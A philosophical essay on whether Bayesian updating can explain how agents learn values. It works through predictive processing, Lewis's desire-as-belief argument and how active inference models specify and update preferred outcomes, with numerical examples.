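Setting precision by reliability, as in perception, would weaken the prediction she should keep and preserve the one she should revise. Suppose the brain sets a prediction's precision to the inverse of its average squared error. After a hundred errors of 6, the average squared error is 36, so the hydration prediction gets a precision of about 0.03. The prediction that she drinks from the tap when she is thirsty has hardly ever failed, so its precision stays high. She would come to accept being thirsty and would keep drinking from the contaminated tap.

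Junker and colleagues raise a more general worry about tuning that depends on context. If the person adjusts the precision of her predictions as she sees fit, her motives already influence the adjustment, and the theory explains one agent by placing another inside her. They also insist that the account of precision must stay within Bayesian limits, since otherwise its proponents can no longer claim that Bayesian updating is enough.

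A defender can answer that no inner agent is necessary, because the brain could learn from experience which contexts call for which precision. That seems possible. But if the woman drinks contaminated water and falls ill, she learns through Bayesian updating that illness follows contaminated water. This gives her a reason to drop the prediction about the tap only if she already firmly predicts that she will stay well.

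### Slow and fast levels

That suggests a different reply, based on the layers of the predictive model. The prediction that she will be hydrated and well could be at a high level and change very slowly or not at all. The prediction that she will drink from this particular tap could be at a lower level and change within a morning. After the letter, the lower prediction changes but the higher one stays, so she goes to the shop.

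The lower prediction must still be precise enough to move her while she fills the glass. The brain can work it out afresh from the higher prediction and her current beliefs about taps and shops, keep it precise for the few seconds the movement takes, and then drop it. Steps 1 and 2 are therefore true of different predictions and don't contradict each other. I think this is a good reply for the contaminated water case.

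The difficulty moves to the top level. If the highest predictions never change, the agent never comes to want anything new for its own sake. If they change slowly by Bayesian updating, contrary experience still erodes them, and someone who had gone short of water for long enough would come to expect to be short of it.

Adjusting the learning rate also seems to be the wrong solution. A single bout of sickness can put a person off a drink for years, as in taste aversion, while being thirsty a thousand times shouldn't reduce her interest in water at all. No single learning rate gives both results. A modeller could treat the sickness as extremely precise evidence, but it would then be evidence that the drink makes her ill, and the theory would still have to explain why that belief puts her off the drink.

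### Writing in the exceptions

Step 5 concerns predictions that already contain their own exceptions, such as "unless the water is contaminated, when I am thirsty, I will drink water". With a prediction like this, ordinary Bayesian updating handles the letter very well. Suppose that when she is thirsty, the woman gives a probability of 0.99 to drinking from the tap if the water is clean and 0.02 if it is contaminated. Before the letter, she thinks contamination has a probability of 0.01, so her overall probability of drinking is:

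0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 0.98

The letter raises the probability of contamination to 0.99, which gives:

0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.02 ≈ 0.03

She stops drinking from the tap, although neither of the two conditional predictions has changed, and she would do so however resistant to revision they were. If the dry weekend on the hill is no evidence about contamination, and the conditional predictions are firm, that weekend has almost no effect on what she does at home. Step 4 is therefore false of an agent whose model already has the right exceptions, and the argument depends on step 5.

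Junker and colleagues object that even a simple creature would need a virtually infinite number of conditions and would have to be born with expectations for nearly every situation it might meet. In an earlier paper, Klein similarly argues that predictive solutions to the dark room problem are either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable.

The number of conditions she needs depends on how they combine. Suppose there are twenty possible reasons not to drink from a glass, such as that the water is contaminated, that it belongs to someone else, or that she is fasting before an operation. If any one of them is enough alone, she needs twenty exceptions. If every combination calls for its own response, she needs 2²⁰ entries, or a little over a million. Real cases fall in between. Contaminated water may be worth drinking if she is about to die of thirst, and someone else's water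 may be fine to drink if the owner is a friend. If only pairs of conditions interact, she needs 190 entries on top of the original twenty, for a total of 210.

She can also replace the list with one exception, "unless it will make me ill". This covers contaminated water, sea water and water with antifreeze in it, as well as hazards she has never heard of, as long as somebody tells her that they cause illness. She can learn which liquids cause illness by Bayesian updating, so she doesn't need to be born knowing about antifreeze. "Virtually infinite" is therefore too strong for an agent with a reasonable causal model of the world.

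This leaves open where the general exception came from. She can hardly have learned it by watching herself refuse harmful drinks, because on this theory she refuses them only if she already predicts that she will. She might have learned it from her parents, or inherited it. Either way, conditioning on the letter only selected a response that her model already contained.

### Whether the water case involves a change in values

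If the exception is "unless it will make me ill", the letter probably did not change any of the woman's final values. She is as averse to illness as before, and her new preference for the shop is instrumental.

Planning as inference shows how this would work. Suppose the assumed outcome is that she is hydrated and well by lunchtime. Before the letter, she thinks that drinking from the tap gives this outcome a probability of 0.95 and going to the shop gives it 0.80, because the shop may be shut. If both plans are equally probable at first, the probability that she uses the tap is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 0.54. After the letter, she thinks the tap gives the outcome a probability of only 0.10, so the probability that she uses it falls to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.80), or about 0.11. She assumed the same outcome throughout and changed only her beliefs about the consequences of her actions.

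This objection seriously weakens the argument as it stands because it removes the support for step 2. The water case shows that agents must revise some of the expectations that lead to action, but not that they must revise the ones that serve as final values. The objection also doesn't require the aversion to illness to be innate, since the agent could have acquired it at any time before that morning.

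Klein could fairly reply that his opponent has now divided the mind into an outcome that evidence doesn't change and beliefs about means that it does. These look very like a desire and a set of beliefs. The reply has some force against the claim that a single kind of state does everything. But it concerns motivation, and someone could accept the division and still hold that all learning is Bayesian, because on this picture the desire-like part never changes. To show that learning values requires a non-Bayesian rule, as Junker and colleagues want to, they need a case in which that part does change.

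### What a change in final value would look like

A better case is a woman who falls ill from tap water and can't bear its taste afterwards, even when she is sure the water is safe again. If her aversion were only instrumental, she should go back to drinking it. If she is as thirsty as she used to be and still can't bear to drink it, her beliefs about safety and thirst don't explain the aversion. The comparison has to hold her thirst constant because water appeals less to people who have just drunk a glass, even if they have learned nothing.

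A defender of fixed values can reply that the drinker has always wanted to avoid revolting tastes and now predicts that the water will have one. But the water's chemistry is the same as it was before she was ill, and her belief then that it tasted good was true. Her reaction to the taste has changed, so she hasn't corrected a mistake about the water. Bayesian updating can help her keep track of that change but doesn't explain why it happened. The defender can keep the final value fixed by describing it as "pleasant experiences", but then something else has to explain how experiences become pleasant or unpleasant.

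A first taste is much weaker evidence of a change in value, because someone who likes mineral water at the first sip may only have learned that she would have liked it all along. To show a change, she would have to respond differently to something whose taste and effects she already knew.

Repetition complicates matters further, since Van de Cruys and colleagues hold that an action gains precision through Bayesian learning as a person repeats it. A student might learn the piano only to please her father, yet keep playing for years after his death, with nobody listening. Her original reason is gone, so playing may seem to have become a new final value for her. A predictive theorist can instead say that thousands of hours of practice have taught her to expect to play, and that this expectation now moves her to do so.

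To tell these explanations apart, we need cases in which value and frequency diverge. A commuter who has stood on a packed train every weekday for ten years confidently predicts the journey, and she may even set off for the station by mistake on a day off. She still takes the first job that lets her work from home. The pianist would go out of her way to find a piano if she lost her own. If both had repeated their routines equally often and predicted them equally well, a count of past experience couldn't explain why only the pianist came to want hers.

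## Lewis's argument that desire is not a kind of belief

The commuter and the pianist may expect their routines equally strongly, but only the pianist wants hers. David Lewis's remark that "any values can go with any credences" covers cases like this, and Junker and colleagues trace Klein's challenge to it. Lewis also gave a proof, more precise than the remark, that desires do not match beliefs about what is good. The proof concerns a different kind of theory from the one Klein attacks.

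### The thesis

In *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, Lewis (1999) describes a department that must choose between two candidates. Neiss is an old friend and would be a pleasant colleague. Meane is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. A voter who chooses Meane because it would be good to hire him seems to act on a belief and against all his own desires. Lewis replies that some desires are cold. The voter wants to hire the best candidate, though without the enthusiasm he feels for Neiss.

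An opponent can accept this and say that the cold desire just is the belief that hiring Meane would be good. The voter's feelings won't settle the question, so Lewis turned the opponent's view into an equation and tested it against decision theory. Lewis (1999), in *Desire as belief II*, which first appeared in 1996, assigns both values and credences to propositions, meaning sets of possible ways for the world to be. On the thesis he attacks, every proposition A has a partner, "A is good", such that for any rational agent:

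V(A) = P(A is good)

V(A) is how much the agent desires A, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P is her degree of belief. If she is 70 per cent sure that rain would be good, she desires rain to degree 0.7. The thesis is compatible with any account of what goodness is, as long as "A is good" is the same proposition for everyone and stays the same when they learn something.

### The contradiction

Lewis also assumes invariance, the principle that learning A does not change how desirable A is. His reason is that a fully specified possibility includes the facts about what is good in it, so we can evaluate it without consulting our own opinions about goodness. He imagines a world in which pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer it forever. He says this world would be good, although he gives the possibility almost no credence.

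When an agent learns A, Bayesian updating moves her credence in "A is good" to P(A is good, given A). If the thesis holds both before and after she learns A, and invariance is true, then:

P(A is good, given A) = V(A) after learning A = V(A) before = P(A is good)

So A and "A is good" must be independent, and they must stay independent whatever else she learns.

Suppose a woman gives a probability of 0.5 to the claim that the water company has switched to a new spring and, independently, 0.5 to the claim that a switch would be good. Each of the four combinations then has a probability of 0.25. An engineer tells her that at least one of the claims is true. This rules out only the combination in which both are false, so the other three rise to 1/3 each. A switch would be good in two of the three, so the probability of that claim is now 2/3. The company has also switched in two of the three,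 but the switch is good in only one of those, so the probability that it is good, given that it has happened, is 1/2. According to the thesis, she should now desire the switch to degree 2/3, and her desire should fall to 1/2 if she learns that it has happened, but invariance rules out that fall.

Other evidence also breaks the independence:

| What she learns | P(A is good) | P(A is good, given A) |
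|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| At least one of A and "A is good" is true | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| They are not both true | 1/3 | 0 |
| If A is true, A is good | 2/3 | 1 |

Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, point out that an agent's desire for A can be much stronger or weaker than their belief that A is good, so replacing strict equality with near-equality would not help. The thesis holds only in trivial cases, such as when the agent is already certain whether A is good.

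Lewis could have avoided the contradiction by giving up Bayesian updating, but he thought it better to give up the thesis that desire is a kind of belief. Although Lewis defends Bayesian updating, Klein can consistently use his work to argue that Bayesian updating is not enough, because Lewis relies on it for changes in belief and Klein doubts only that it can also explain changes in value.

### Conditional beliefs about the good

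The simplest repair is to make the belief conditional. Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, proposes:

V(A) = P(A is good, given A)

In the example, this stays at 1/2 after the engineer speaks and after the woman learns that the company has switched, so the contradiction does not arise.

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, reconstructs Lewis's response to Price. Lewis argues that Price's equation amounts to V(A) = P(G, given A), where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. He thinks this view is the wrong kind of anti-Humeanism because it gives all rational agents the same ultimate aim, though he doesn't try to refute it. Campbell suggests that Price could reply by letting G differ between agents. Two people with identical beliefs could then have different desires because they would measure outcomes against different standards.

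An agent of this kind can use Bayesian updating to learn a lot about what to pursue, as the woman at the tap does when she reads the letter about contamination. But updating never changes her G, so it explains only changes in instrumental value.

Perhaps a particular agent could still satisfy Lewis's original equation, even if rationality doesn't require everyone to. Schwarz, in *The deontic logic of Desire as Belief*, considers an agent called Frederic whose only basic desire is for the world to be as it ought to be. Frederic's credence that A ought to be the case then has to equal his credence that the world is as it should be, given A. Suppose the world would be as it should be if he had tea or if he had coffee, but not if he had neither. Given tea, the world is certainly as it should be, so he must be certain that he ought to have tea. If he is as likely to have coffee as nothing when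 he doesn't have tea, he must also be 50 per cent confident that he ought not to have tea. The equation therefore requires him to be 50 per cent confident that he faces a moral dilemma, in which he both ought and ought not to have tea.

### Letting the meaning of "good" change

Hájek and Pettit instead let the content of "A is good" depend on the agent's state of mind. On one subjectivist theory of ethics, for example, someone who calls a thing good reports that she approves of it. The engineer's remark may change the woman's attitudes, and "a switch is good" may then express a different proposition. The figure of 2/3 belongs to the old proposition, and her desire no longer has to match it.

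Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it too easy. If we can choose a new proposition for each agent on each occasion, we can almost always find one with the right probability. A desire of strength 0.5 for tea matches the belief that a fair coin will land heads, but that belief has nothing to do with tea. Hájek and Pettit answer that a theory such as subjectivism restricts the choice, so the connection need not be trivial. They admit that such theories have trouble explaining disagreement, since someone who approves of something and someone who doesn't can both report their attitudes correctly, but they don't consider this problem decisive.

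The reply is less promising as a theory of how people acquire values. The woman might notice that she keeps choosing mineral water and become more confident that she approves of it, but she would be finding out what she already wants. If her approval itself changes, the meaning of "good" changes with it. Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among propositions whose content is already settled, so it can't explain why her approval changed.

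### Separating facts from evaluations

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, keep the meaning of "good" fixed and restrict the evidence. They describe each possible world as a pair of a factual state and an evaluative state, and the probability of the pair is the product of the two states' probabilities. Purely factual evidence then never affects beliefs about what is good, and if the thesis applies only to factual propositions, it is consistent with invariance. The engineer's remark is not purely factual because it mixes a claim about the spring with a claim about goodness.

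This shows that Lewis's proof depends on allowing such mixtures. Bradley and List don't claim that facts and evaluations are always separate, but they argue that when the two are correlated, there is little reason to accept invariance, because learning that something is true can then be evidence about whether it is good. They conclude that Lewis's argument is "valid only in cases in which it is unsound".

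The consistent version of the thesis is awkward for value learning. Bradley and List think the thesis is least objectionable when it covers only complete factual states, but these are the states whose final value is in question. If beliefs about the goodness of these states are independent of all facts, then drinking, illness or practice at the piano cannot change how much the agent values them. She could still learn from the letter that the tap now leads to a worse state. To let experience change her final values, Bradley and List would have to restore the correlations they removed to keep the thesis consistent with invariance.

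### Rejecting invariance

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), argue that invariance is false in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis himself used. In that theory, the desirability of A measures how welcome the news of A would be, compared with what the agent already expects. If she is already certain of A, it is no news to her, so its desirability is zero.

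Suppose getting a drink is 10 units better than not getting one. If the woman thinks each is equally likely, the desirability of getting the drink is 5 and that of going without is −5. If she is 90 per cent sure she will get it, the figures are 1 and −9, because the good news would now add little and the bad news would be worse. Once she has the drink, the desirability of having it is 0. Economists' measures behave similarly. She might pay for a drink she lacks, but not to make it true that she has the one already in her hand.

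A defender of Lewis could measure desirability on a scale that does not shift with the agent's expectations. If each possible world has a fixed value, the desirability of A is the average value of the worlds in which A is true, weighted by their probabilities given A. Learning A does not change those weights, so A's desirability stays the same, as invariance requires. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that an agent's ranking of worlds can stay the same while her desirabilities change. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether desirability measures how good things would be if A were true or how much of an improvement A would bring.

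Their second objection, which doesn't depend on invariance, is that the thesis confuses being sure that something is good with thinking it very good. Suppose two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen overboard. You are 95 per cent certain that it would be good to save Ann, so by the thesis you desire her rescue to degree 0.95. Saving both is about twice as desirable as saving one, so you would need a credence of about 1.9 that saving both is good, but no credence can exceed 1.

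Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, avoids this by equating desire with expected goodness, which weights each possible degree of goodness by its probability given A. Saving both friends can then be better than saving one, even if you are certain that each rescue would be good. Broome thinks that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept this. But Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, shows that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions can all be true only in trivial cases. Bradley and Stefánsson defend a version in which the worlds that count as good to a given degree change as the agent learns, so they too give up a fixed meaning for "good".

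Bradley and Stefánsson also deny that Lewis's target was anti-Humean. The thesis is about how a rational agent's desires should relate to her beliefs about the good. A Humean can accept that the two should match and still hold that they are separate states that often fail to match. If that is right, neither proving nor refuting the thesis would settle whether motivation needs a desire as well as a belief.

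### What carries over to predictive processing

A prior in predictive processing is usually an expectation that something will occur. The woman's model gives a probability to "I drink", whereas Lewis's theorem is about the probability of "it would be good if I drank". So the theorem doesn't directly refute predictive processing, even if all its premises are true.

A critic could argue similarly against the equation V(A) = P(A). As soon as the woman learned that she was drinking, P(A) would rise to 1, and invariance would fail even if no engineer intervened. But predictive theorists generally explain the strength of a desire by precision as well as probability. They also have a reason to reject invariance, since a fulfilled prediction leaves no error to motivate further action, much as a drink already in hand has no news value in Jeffrey's theory.

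The broader claim that values and credences can vary independently is more useful to Klein. Lewis's theorem doesn't establish this, because it rules out one way of equating desire with belief and leaves others open, such as Price's. Ordinary cases support it better. Suppose two patients are in a hospital that serves only mineral water. Even if they agree about its taste and effects, and each is certain that she will drink it, one may love it while the other merely puts up with it. An anti-Humean could say that they disagree about whether it is good, but that explanation isn't available on a theory whose only priors are about what will occur. On such a theory, the difference has to lie elsewhere, perhaps in precision or in the part of the system that holds the prediction. Choices alone may not identify the difference, since the same choices can sometimes fit more than one combination of beliefs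 and values.

A theory of value learning must therefore include something that can differ between these patients and explain how it changes. Bayesian updating can still explain much of value learning. The letter about contamination changes only the woman's beliefs about what will happen if she drinks from the tap, so Lewis's claim gives no reason to use a non-Bayesian rule in her case.

But if she has a lasting aversion to water she knows to be safe, she now values the same fully described outcome less, and revising the probabilities of outcomes can't produce that change.

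Lewis's argument is consistent with the missing rule being Bayesian. An agent's values could be independent of her expectations at any one time and still change because of what she experiences. Similarly, a savings account can hold any balance at any interest rate, but the rate still helps to determine next year's balance. A modeller could even store the agent's preferences as a second probability distribution, separate from her forecasts, and update it by Bayes' rule.

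## Preferred outcomes as a separate part of the model

Many active inference models already store an agent's preferences apart from its forecasts. Junker and colleagues trace this design to a 2015 paper by Karl Friston and others, in which the agent compares plans by the error it expects from each. If the design works, the woman at the tap can keep revising her beliefs about taps and shops while a steady preference for water moves her to act.

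### The three matrices

The model divides time into steps. At each step the world is in one of a limited number of hidden states, and the agent receives an observation and acts. Three tables of numbers, which modellers call matrices, do most of the work:

- A contains the probability of each observation in each hidden state.
- B contains the probability of each next state, given the present state and what the agent does.
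- C contains the preferred outcomes, in the form of a probability distribution over observations.

Suppose the tap water is contaminated, and the woman can either walk to the shop for a bottle or wait at home for the water company to deliver one. In her B matrix, the probability that she ends up with a bottle is 0.8 if she walks, because the shop may be shut, and 0.2 if she waits. In her A matrix, she gets a drink of water if and only if she has a bottle. She therefore predicts water with a probability of 0.8 if she walks and 0.2 if she waits. Her C matrix gives 0.9 to water and 0.1 to no water.

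If she hears that the shop is shut, B changes and so does her prediction for walking. C stays as it was.

### How the agent scores a plan

Each plan gets a score, its expected free energy, and lower scores are better. Van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, write it as the sum of two terms:

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

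Risk has a technical meaning here. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the predicted outcomes from the preferred ones, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

risk = sum over outcomes of: predicted probability × ln (predicted probability / preferred probability)

It is zero when the two distributions match. For the woman's two plans:

- Walking: 0.8 × ln (0.8 / 0.9) + 0.2 × ln (0.2 / 0.1) ≈ 0.04
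- Waiting: 0.2 × ln (0.2 / 0.9) + 0.8 × ln (0.8 / 0.1) ≈ 1.36

Ambiguity is zero in both cases, because once she knows whether she has a bottle, she knows whether she will drink. The agent then gives each plan a probability proportional to exp(−expected free energy), which is about 0.96 for walking and 0.26 for waiting. Dividing 0.96 by the sum of the two gives walking a probability of 79 per cent.

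How decisive she is depends on two numbers. The first is the probability that C gives to water. If it were 0.99 instead of 0.9, she would walk about 94 per cent of the time. The second is a precision, which the agent in *Active inference and learning* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2016) multiplies by expected free energy before turning the result into probabilities. With the original C and a precision of 2, she would walk about 93 per cent of the time, so it would be hard to tell from her choices between these two plans which number had changed. This precision belongs to plans and is separate from the precision of a prediction about the body or the world. Junker and colleagues use it to describe a dieter who can recognise that the cake would satisfy one of her preferences and still leave it, because the plan of keeping to her diet has a high precision. If she had only stubborn predictions,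 she would have to predict that she won't eat the cake.

Ambiguity matters when a state does not determine what the agent will observe. Suppose the woman knows that the park's fountain is working, but it gives water only 80 per cent of the time. The predicted outcomes are the same as for the shop, so the risk is again 0.04. But even though she knows the state, she can't be sure she will get water, which adds an ambiguity of 0.50, for a total of 0.54. If these were her only two plans, she would choose the shop about 62 per cent of the time.

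An equivalent formula shows why:

expected free energy = −(expected information gain + expected log preference)

Both plans have an expected log preference of −0.54. The shop adds an information gain of 0.50, since she would find out whether it was open, and the fountain adds nothing. The logarithm of C therefore works like a utility, as Friston and colleagues point out, and the information gain works like curiosity. According to *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), an agent brings its predictions into line with its preferences when there is no ambiguity, and looks for information when it has no preferences.

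The formula can favour a likely drink over a certain one, which would be strange in a thirsty person. If a neighbour offered the woman a bottle, so that water was certain, the risk would be ln (1 / 0.9), or about 0.11, which is worse than the 0.04 for the shop. This is because C is a target for the whole distribution of outcomes, and by this measure an 80 per cent chance of water is closer to 90 per cent than certainty is. In terms of the second formula, she gives up a sure drink to find out whether the shop is open. A modeller can prevent this by raising the 0.9 to 0.99, which gives the shop a risk of 0.43 and the bottle only 0.01, but the formula gives no reason for choosing 0.99.

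### Two versions of the theory

Junker and colleagues argue that writers on predictive processing have conflated two theories. In what they call optimistic predictive processing, the agent has predictions but no separate desires, and some of its predictions are favourable enough, and resist revision enough, to drive action. In preference predictive processing, the agent scores its plans against preferred outcomes, which Junker and colleagues think are desires under another name.

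They illustrate this with an agent in a world where everything it sees is either red or blue. Its C matrix makes red a preferred outcome and blue an undesirable one. The agent doesn't know at first which places are which colour, and when it explores, it finds only blue. It correctly learns to expect blue everywhere and stores this in its A matrix, but its C matrix doesn't change, so it still prefers red.

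An agent can have a preference that currently has no effect on its behaviour. Suppose C gives 0.9 to red and 0.1 to blue. While every plan leads to blue, every plan has the same risk, ln (1 / 0.1) or about 2.30, so the preference doesn't affect what the agent does. But if someone opens a door to a red room, and the agent learns that the door leads there, the risk of going through it is only 0.11. If neither option involves any ambiguity, the agent goes through the door 90 per cent of the time. An agent that had come to prefer blue would usually stay where it was.

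An optimistic agent in the same world would face Klein's dilemma. It would either learn to predict blue and have no reason to use the door, or keep expecting red where it has only seen blue. Junker and colleagues cite the philosopher Wanja Wiese, who says that this kind of agent must systematically misrepresent its environment to act well.

They identify preferred outcomes as desires because the agent judges plans against them and because they don't depend on its beliefs about how the environment works. A chess player likewise compares the position a move would lead to with the kind of position she wants, and discovering that she is losing doesn't make her want to lose.

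This answers Klein's challenge as far as motivation goes, because C is firm while A and B can be revised. The contaminated water example doesn't require a change in C either, provided that C is a preference for drinking safely rather than for drinking from the tap.

### Whether a preferred outcome is a belief

The models' developers describe them differently. According to Friston and colleagues, preferences are "simply outcomes that an agent or phenotype expects to encounter", and behaviour fulfils optimistic predictions. On this description, the new models keep the optimistic theory and improve its planning. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston go further in their 2022 textbook, which Junker and colleagues quote at length. They say that using expected free energy amounts to giving the agent an implicit prior belief that it will realise its preferences, so that preferring a course of action becomes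 a belief about what the agent will do and encounter. They admit that this looks strange to anyone used to keeping value and belief apart.

There is something right in this. The agent does have a belief about what it will do, because the probabilities it gives to its plans are also its expectations about its own behaviour. The woman expects to walk to the shop with a probability of 0.79, and C helped to produce that number. But C and her expectation are not the same. Over both plans, she expects water with a probability of:

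0.79 × 0.8 + 0.21 × 0.2 ≈ 0.67

Her C assigns water a probability of 0.9. If C were her belief about what she would encounter, she would have two incompatible beliefs about the same drink, and nothing in the model would treat the conflict as a mistake to correct. The agent in the blue world is a more extreme case, because it expects no red at all, yet its C assigns red 0.9.

Champion, Bowman and colleagues point out in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* that authors often write the preference distribution as P(o), which is also the symbol for the overall probability of an observation under the agent's model. The two distributions are different, but Champion and colleagues find earlier work that equated them. In their own account, preferences are a target distribution outside the generative model, and van Oostrum and colleagues also keep preferences separate from the model. Friston and colleagues,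 however, count C among the parameters of the generative model and say that preferences complete it. Where to draw the boundary of the model seems to me a matter of convention, since the difference between 0.67 and 0.9 remains either way.

In the standard models, no observation changes C. This makes it hard to defend C as a more general belief about what a creature like this one typically encounters. Such a belief could survive a bad day or a bad year, as a person can believe during a cold summer that summers are usually warm, but a lifetime of blue ought to count against it. Even if C is called a belief, it can still work as a desire when the system uses it to choose what to bring about, because a Bayesian belief can have either direction of fit.

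Some theorists have a more general reason for resisting this. The free energy principle is the claim that any system that persists will appear to model and predict its exchanges with its environment, and Friston has at times taken it to imply that goals and rewards don't really exist. Junker and colleagues reply that whether this follows depends on what the principle describes. The conclusion follows if the principle describes the mechanism inside the system and every such mechanism rules out desires. But if the principle means only that we can describe the system as if it minimised free energy, the mechanism could contain anything, including desires.

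Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) reach a similar verdict, though they are more sympathetic to the principle. According to Junker and colleagues, they argue that some terms in the formula for expected free energy play the role of desires in everyday psychology, with a world-to-mind direction of fit, so an organism that the principle describes can still have desires. Smith and colleagues aim to show that the formalism is consistent with everyday talk, while Junker and colleagues also ask how the desire-like part changes.

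### Where the preferences come from

In most of these models, the person who built the model sets C, and it doesn't change. Van Oostrum and colleagues assume that the preference distribution is "given to the agent". They set out Bayesian rules for learning A, B and the agent's beliefs about its starting state, but not C. Junker and colleagues find far less written about updating C than about updating A and B, although Sajid and colleagues proposed a Bayesian rule for updating C in 2021.

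In a common test problem, an agent starts at the centre of a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm and a loss in the other, and a cue elsewhere in the maze indicates which arm has the reward. The modeller writes the agent's preferences into C by hand. *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry*, a worked example for researchers, explains that after filling in A and B "we have to specify the preferences" in C. Van Oostrum and colleagues choose weights of 3 for a reward, 2 for nothing and 1 for a loss.

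The agent doesn't learn its attitude to gambling, because the designer's choice of weights already determines it. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69, while an even chance of 3 or 1 has an average logarithm of 0.55, so apart from any information it might gain, the agent prefers getting nothing to picking an arm at random. If the designer had written 5 instead of 3, the gamble would average 0.80 and the agent would prefer it.

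The designer must decide how to represent even a lack of preference. In *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022), leaving a variable out of the preferences amounts to preferring whatever the agent predicts for it, so the variable's risk is zero. If the designer instead gives two outcomes equal weight, a plan that makes either one certain has a risk of ln 2, or 0.69, while a plan that makes them equally likely has none, so the agent prefers variety.

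In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards. Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022), in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, describe these rewards as part of the environment, whereas an active inference agent brings its own preferences to any environment. The difference is often smaller in practice. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, note that when researchers put active inference agents into standard reinforcement learning tasks, they commonly treat the task's reward signal as the observation the agent prefers.

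Torresan and colleagues say that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how to specify preferences or what difference the specification makes. To study this, they ran agents in a three-by-three grid. Each agent started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right. It could see which square it was in but had to learn how its actions moved it. Six of the 256 possible four-move plans reached the goal.

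The four kinds of agent differed only in their preferences. A hard goal put nearly all the probability on a single square, and a soft goal spread it over several squares according to their distance from the target. Some agents also had goal shaping, meaning their preferred square changed at each step to mark out a route. The other agents' preferences stayed the same. The researchers ran ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

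| Preferences | Reaching the goal |
|---|---|
| Hard, with shaping | All ten agents in every episode from the eighth on |
| Soft, with shaping | Slower to learn, with occasional failures throughout |
| Hard, no shaping | A sharp drop around episode 50, then at least 60 per cent of agents in most episodes |
| Soft, no shaping | A similar pattern, with slightly more successes overall |

The agents with shaping unsurprisingly succeeded, since the designers had more or less told them which way to go. These agents also learned less about how their actions moved them around the grid. The agents without shaping made more mistakes but eventually discovered all six routes, and Torresan and colleagues suggest that they might cope better if a route were blocked.

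A result from one small grid and ten agents of each kind can't show how preferences work in general, but it does qualify the claim that beliefs and preferences are independent in these models. The independence that Junker and colleagues describe concerns the update rules, and the rule for updating B doesn't include C. In practice, preferences can still influence beliefs a good deal. Agents with different preferences ended up with different beliefs because their preferences determined where they went and what they saw there.

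The experiment is informative about value learning mainly because the researchers had to specify the agents' preferences in advance. They note that active inference agents, with a few exceptions, can't learn what they should do. When preferences differed between agents, it was because the researchers had entered different numbers. Natural selection could plausibly set an animal's starting preferences in the same way, but not a taste for mineral water that someone acquires at forty.

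### Preferences that do not fit the model

A designer also has to decide whether the preferences, C, cover hidden states or observations. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) gives a different formula for risk in each case. The choice matters in some situations, but not for the woman at the shop, because having a bottle and drinking water always go together.

Champion and colleagues show that an agent with preferences of both kinds can't choose them freely. Their example has two states and two observations, and a water tank with a bad gauge fits their numbers. The gauge reads "full" 60 per cent of the time when the tank is full and 40 per cent of the time when it is empty. Suppose the owner's preferred distribution is to see "full" 80 per cent of the time. If she prefers a full tank with probability x, her preferences agree only if:

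0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.8

The solution is x = 2, which leaves −1 for an empty tank, and neither number can be a probability. Even if the tank is always full, the gauge will read "full" only 60 per cent of the time. With this gauge, a preference over readings corresponds to a preference over the tank only if it gives "full" a probability between 40 and 60 per cent.

Champion and colleagues stress that a model with preferences over observations alone, or over states alone, works well. The problem comes from using both together, or from switching between versions of the formula that assume one or the other. It does not arise when each state produces its own observation without error.

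Where it applies, though, learning about the world can change which preferences are possible. If an engineer mends the gauge so that it is right 90 per cent of the time in both states, a preference for seeing "full" 80 per cent of the time becomes acceptable, and it corresponds to a preference of 0.875 for a full tank. If the owner instead starts with a preference about the tank, and wants it full with a probability of 1, the matching preference over readings is to see "full" 60 per cent of the time before the repair and 90 per cent afterwards. Bayesian learning about the gauge would be enough to produce that change, while her preference for a full tank stays the same.

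## Learning preferences by counting what happens

Repairing the gauge doesn't give the tank's owner a new final preference. To gain one, an agent needs a rule that changes the C matrix itself. In *Active inference*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) proposed such a rule, which uses only Bayesian updating. Their paper, published in *Neural Computation* in 2021, compares active inference with reinforcement learning, and the rule appears in its last set of simulations. The agent counts the outcomes it encounters and comes to prefer the frequent ones.

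### From counts to preferences

Suppose only two things can happen to an agent: it falls into a hole or it finds a Frisbee. It starts with a count of 1 for each and adds 1 whenever an outcome occurs. After eight holes and two Frisbees, the counts are 9 and 3. Dividing each by the total gives the new preferences:

- Hole: 9 / 12 = 0.75
- Frisbee: 3 / 12 = 0.25

This is Bayes' rule in a convenient form. Let p be the preference for the hole. The agent doesn't know p, so it has a probability distribution over the possible values. Sajid and colleagues use a Dirichlet distribution, which for two outcomes gives each value of p a density proportional to:

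p^(hole count − 1) × (1 − p)^(Frisbee count − 1)

When both counts are 1, both exponents are 0 and every value of p is equally likely. Observing a hole, which has probability p, multiplies the density by p and so raises the first exponent by 1. Eight holes and two Frisbees therefore give p^8 × (1 − p)^2, and the mean of p under that distribution is 0.75.

The larger the starting counts, the less each observation changes the preference. If the agent had started from counts of 100 and 100, the same ten observations would have raised its preference for holes only to 108 / 210, or 0.51.

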